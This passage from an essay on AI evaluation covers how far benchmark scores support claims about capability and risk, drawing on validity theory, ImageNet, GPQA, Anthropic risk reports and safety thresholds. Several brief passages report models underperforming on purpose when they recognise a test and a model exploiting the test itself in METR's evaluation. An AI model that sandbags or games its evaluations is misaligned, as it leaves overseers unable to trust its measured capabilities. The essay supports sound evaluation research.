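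Suppose one study finds that the tool makes a serious error in 20% of its memos, and another finds that lawyers catch 90% of serious errors in memos. Multiplying 20% by the 10% that lawyers miss suggests that 2% of memos will reach clients with a serious error. But the lawyers in the second study may have reviewed memos by junior colleagues, whose errors are easier to notice. If lawyers catch only half of the tool's serious errors, 10% of memos will reach clients with one. The 2% estimate would then be too low by a factor of five, even if both studies were exactly right about what they measured.

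Whenever a claim combines two studies, Reynolds proposes comparing their systems, populations of cases, conditions, outcomes and periods. He acknowledges that Kane's framework already allows for such checks but thinks they are easily missed in AI because developers, customers and researchers produce the evidence separately. He cites companies that advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) based on how the tools were built. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

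### Solving 75% of the problems and reasoning at human level

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) start from a claim and ask what evidence it needs. In their main example, an AI system correctly answers 15 of 20 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. One person reports that it solved 75% of these problems, and another claims it reasons about mathematics as well as people do.

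The evaluator first states the claim exactly, then decides whether it concerns something directly measurable, which Salaudeen and colleagues call a criterion, or a construct, which can't be measured directly. "Accuracy on the exercises in this linear algebra textbook" is a criterion because someone can set the exercises and mark the answers, whereas "mathematical reasoning" is a construct. The evaluator then asks how the criterion or construct in the claim relates to what the test measured.

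If a claim is about the same thing the test measures, the main questions are whether the items cover the relevant material (content validity) and whether the result holds in other settings (external validity). For example, if the claim is about Olympiad problems in general, the 20 problems should cover the usual topics. For a score of 75% on 20 problems, the 95% interval runs from about 56% to 94%. With 2,000 problems it would run from about 73% to 77%, and this added precision would meaningfully strengthen the evidence for the claim.

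If an evaluator uses Olympiad scores to support a claim about a different criterion, such as performance on linear algebra textbook exercises, they also need evidence of criterion validity, meaning that one score predicts the other. They could check this by giving several models both tests. Salaudeen and colleagues think this inference may be reasonable because the two kinds of problems draw on related techniques.

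If the claim is about a construct, such as mathematical reasoning, the evaluator also needs evidence of construct validity. Olympiad scores should correlate with other measures of mathematical reasoning and not merely reflect memorisation, and the problems should cover the parts of reasoning that a theory of it identifies. "At human level" adds a comparison with people, so the evaluator must also specify which people and show that the test works the same way for them as for the model. Increasing the number of problems from 20 to 2,000 would not provide any of this evidence.

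Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on an interpretation of a test result. If developers treat Olympiad problems as the measure of reasoning, they may neglect other reasoning skills.

In the talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Reuel (2025) criticises Anthropic for presenting a score of 87% on GPQA as a measure of "graduate-level reasoning", and notes that many other developers do the same. GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. One user might conclude from the score that the model can help with high school homework, and another that it can write a research paper, but these claims need very different evidence.

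Salaudeen and colleagues examined the evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA. Experts wrote the questions and did much better on them than non-experts, which suggests that the test reflects specialised knowledge. But the paper includes no test of whether scores predict results on graduate exams, or whether they reflect reasoning more than memorised facts. The evidence is therefore fairly good for a claim about ability in biology, physics and chemistry, but poor for a claim about general reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues would keep the narrower claims that a benchmark supports rather than discard the benchmark because it fails to support the broadest one.

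### What each inference assumes

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) give a more detailed list of assumptions in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. They write an inference from a benchmark as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measured scores of a set of models, A is the additional assumptions and I is the conclusion. Because the conclusion depends on the assumptions as well as the scores, it is only as secure as the assumptions.

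Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that are sufficient, though not always necessary, for generalisation: the test data are independent of the models, the items are independent draws from one population, and there are enough items. Adding items helps only with the last condition. For extrapolation to other benchmarks, they require results that hold up across related tasks and scoring methods. They distinguish this from conceptualisation, the inference from benchmarks to a task in general, which requires the items, their categories and the scoring rule to represent that task.

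ImageNet is a benchmark on which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and many researchers took this as progress in image classification generally. The test set was large enough to give precise scores. But when other researchers collected new photographs and tried to follow the original procedure, accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower, probably because the new photographs differed subtly from the old ones.

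The scoring rule was also doubtful. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and its answer counted as correct if any of them matched the official label. For a photograph of a miniature schnauzer, a program that guessed miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan would get full marks. About a fifth of the photographs had more than one plausible label, so sensible answers could be marked wrong.

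However, the models' ranking hardly changed on the new photographs, and it was similar on other image benchmarks. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which methods are better, but not about how often they will be wrong elsewhere. More generally, they recommend that when the evidence for an assumption is weak, researchers narrow the claim until it no longer needs that assumption.

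A claim about a language model's capability requires a plausible theory of that capability, such as a nomological network, and test items that represent the behaviour the theory links to it. Freiesleben and Zezulka think that researchers don't yet have such theories for language models, and that decades of work on human cognition show how hard they are to develop.

### Why a failure shows less than a success

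If a model finds a real security flaw in a program, it can find such a flaw under those conditions. If it finds nothing, it may lack the skill, but the evaluator may also have used a poor prompt, withheld a useful tool or stopped the run too early. The model may even have done badly on purpose because it recognised the test. So a claim that a model can't do something has to cover conditions nobody has tried.

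Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous skill. The evaluator's prompts and tools would bring out the skill in 70% of the models that have it, and models without it always fail. If this model fails, the probability that it has the skill falls to 7%. If it fails 10,000 times instead of 100 with the same prompts and tools, the upper 95% limit on its success rate under those conditions falls from about 3% to 0.03%, but the probability that it has the skill stays at 7%. To get that probability below 1%, the evaluator would need prompts and tools that bring out the skill in at least 96% of the models that have it.

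Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a similar problem in sociology. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used survey data to predict outcomes for American 15-year-olds, including their school grades and whether their families were in hardship. On a scale from 0 (no better than guessing the average) to 1 (perfect), the best score for any outcome was 0.23. This supports the conclusion that predictions from the usual kinds of data will probably be poor, but it doesn't show that such outcomes are unpredictable. The survey covered only 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables, and left out things that mattered. In later interviews, researchers learned that one child with unexpectedly good grades had strong support from outside the immediate family, which the survey hadn't recorded.

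An inability claim was also central to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers, so the risk of that model or a weaker one automating any kind of research and development was very low. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that they could no longer show what it could not do. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

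Suppose all 16 staff surveyed had said that the model could not do a junior researcher's job. The share of similar staff who disagree could still be as high as 17%. A unanimous survey of 160 would reduce that limit to about 2%. The larger survey would measure staff opinion more precisely, but it would not show whether the staff were right, or whether their opinion about AI research applies to research in other fields. The survey is still some evidence, because people who use a model every day with good tools may know more about its limits than a short benchmark can reveal. A trial in which the model tried to do a junior researcher's work would test the claim more directly.

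### When a success misleads

A success is strong evidence only if the model could not have passed by a shortcut. In the dangerous-skill example, a success raises the probability that the model has the skill from 20% to 100% if models without it always fail. If one in ten models without the skill could pass by remembering an answer or exploiting the scoring program, a success raises the probability only to 64%.

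The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally said that Anthropic had trained the model only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. Anthropic later corrected this because it had also trained the model on the public test puzzles. It replaced a chart of public test scores with scores from a semi-private set that it had not used for training. These scores are much better evidence that the model can solve new puzzles of this type, but they don't show how well it would do on puzzles of a different type.

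Models also exploit the test itself, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, cites similar cases but cautions that they don't show how common such behaviour is. A model that cheats this way has still shown that it can find and use a weakness in software.

A success always shows that the model can do something, but the evaluator may describe that ability wrongly. Reynolds compares this to a problem posed by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Each is also "grue", Goodman's word for things that are green if first examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Both descriptions fit these emeralds, but they imply different colours for any first examined after that date. Similarly, a model's correct answers on a legal benchmark may fit "legal reasoning", "answering questions about a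 supplied text" and "recognising questions from familiar sources" equally well. A task that requires the model to find current cases and compare them could distinguish between these descriptions.

### Safety thresholds

Developers often have to act before they know which description is right. Several have set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which include stronger protection against weapons-related misuse and theft of the model. The company said this was a precaution and it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

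Higher thresholds can be even harder to test. *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025), a critical blog post about that document, quotes part of Anthropic's definition of the next level, ASL-4. A model would reach it by raising a second-tier state's bioweapons programme to the standard of a first-tier one. No evaluator can compare two such programmes, one run with the model and one without. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.5 had not crossed the threshold, but the post's author stresses Anthropic's caveat about what it could not rule out.

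A developer can make a reasonable decision about safeguards without settling what the tests measure. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cause 100 units of harm, and that safeguards would prevent all of it but do 1 unit of harm themselves, counting their expense and the legitimate uses they block. Safeguards are then worth having whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1%. Two experts who disagree about what the tests measure may put that probability at 5% and 40%, but both should favour safeguards.

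Removing the safeguards requires much stronger evidence. In the earlier example, there was still a 7% probability that the model had the skill after it failed the test, which is above 1%. The developer should keep the safeguards whether the model passes or fails, so the test can't affect that decision. Cook and Hatala mention the advice to doctors not to order a test that won't change the patient's treatment. A developer in this position should look for better ways to bring out the skill, or skip the test and use the safeguards.

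A good outcome doesn't show that the process behind it was sound. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator thezvi thought Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 safeguards, but also that its process for making such decisions was breaking down and would not reliably lead to the right decision for Opus 5.

### When is a proxy good enough?

Some theorists think a score can justify a decision even if nobody knows what it measures. Salaudeen and colleagues draw on the psychologists Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, who judge a test largely by its usefulness for its purpose. If Olympiad scores reliably predict results in college linear algebra, people can use them for that prediction while still debating whether the scores reflect reasoning or pattern recognition. Cizek likewise argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that support for the meaning of a score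 differs from support for its use, and that calling both "validity" has held the field back.

Relying on a proxy seems reasonable when somebody has checked its predictions under the conditions in which people will use it. But a proxy that works for one decision may fail for another. Cook and Hatala give the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Many doctors no longer recommend it for screening, because levels are often high in men without cancer and treating the cancers it finds often does not help the patient. It remains useful for monitoring men already treated for prostate cancer.

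The opposing worry is that people will take a precise score as reassurance about something it doesn't measure. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act mentions benchmarks as indicators of whether a model poses systemic risk, a classification that brings additional legal duties. They warn that the classification could create "a false sense of security" if the benchmarks don't capture that risk. Ulurmak and Kurban add that a proxy may stop tracking its target once developers optimise for it, so a prediction that held for older models may fail for newer ones.

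Suppose a developer adds safeguards if a model would succeed at more than 50% of some dangerous tasks in real use, and the model scores 40% on a test. The test score differs from the real success rate by an unknown amount, which is zero on average and has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The table shows the probability that the real rate is above 50%, calculated first from the test's error bar alone and then with this difference included.

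| Number of items | From the error bar alone | Including the unknown difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 18% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 16% |

A 10,000-item test could seem to rule out the danger when there is still about a one in six chance of it. Whether the test is good enough depends on how much of that risk is acceptable. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that the people responsible decide this in advance, demand stronger evidence where the possible harm is greater, and publish their reasons. A developer who had set the limit at 20% could release the model without safeguards after either test, but one who had set it at 5% would need safeguards after both. The second developer would learn more from comparing the test with real use than from adding another 10,000 items.
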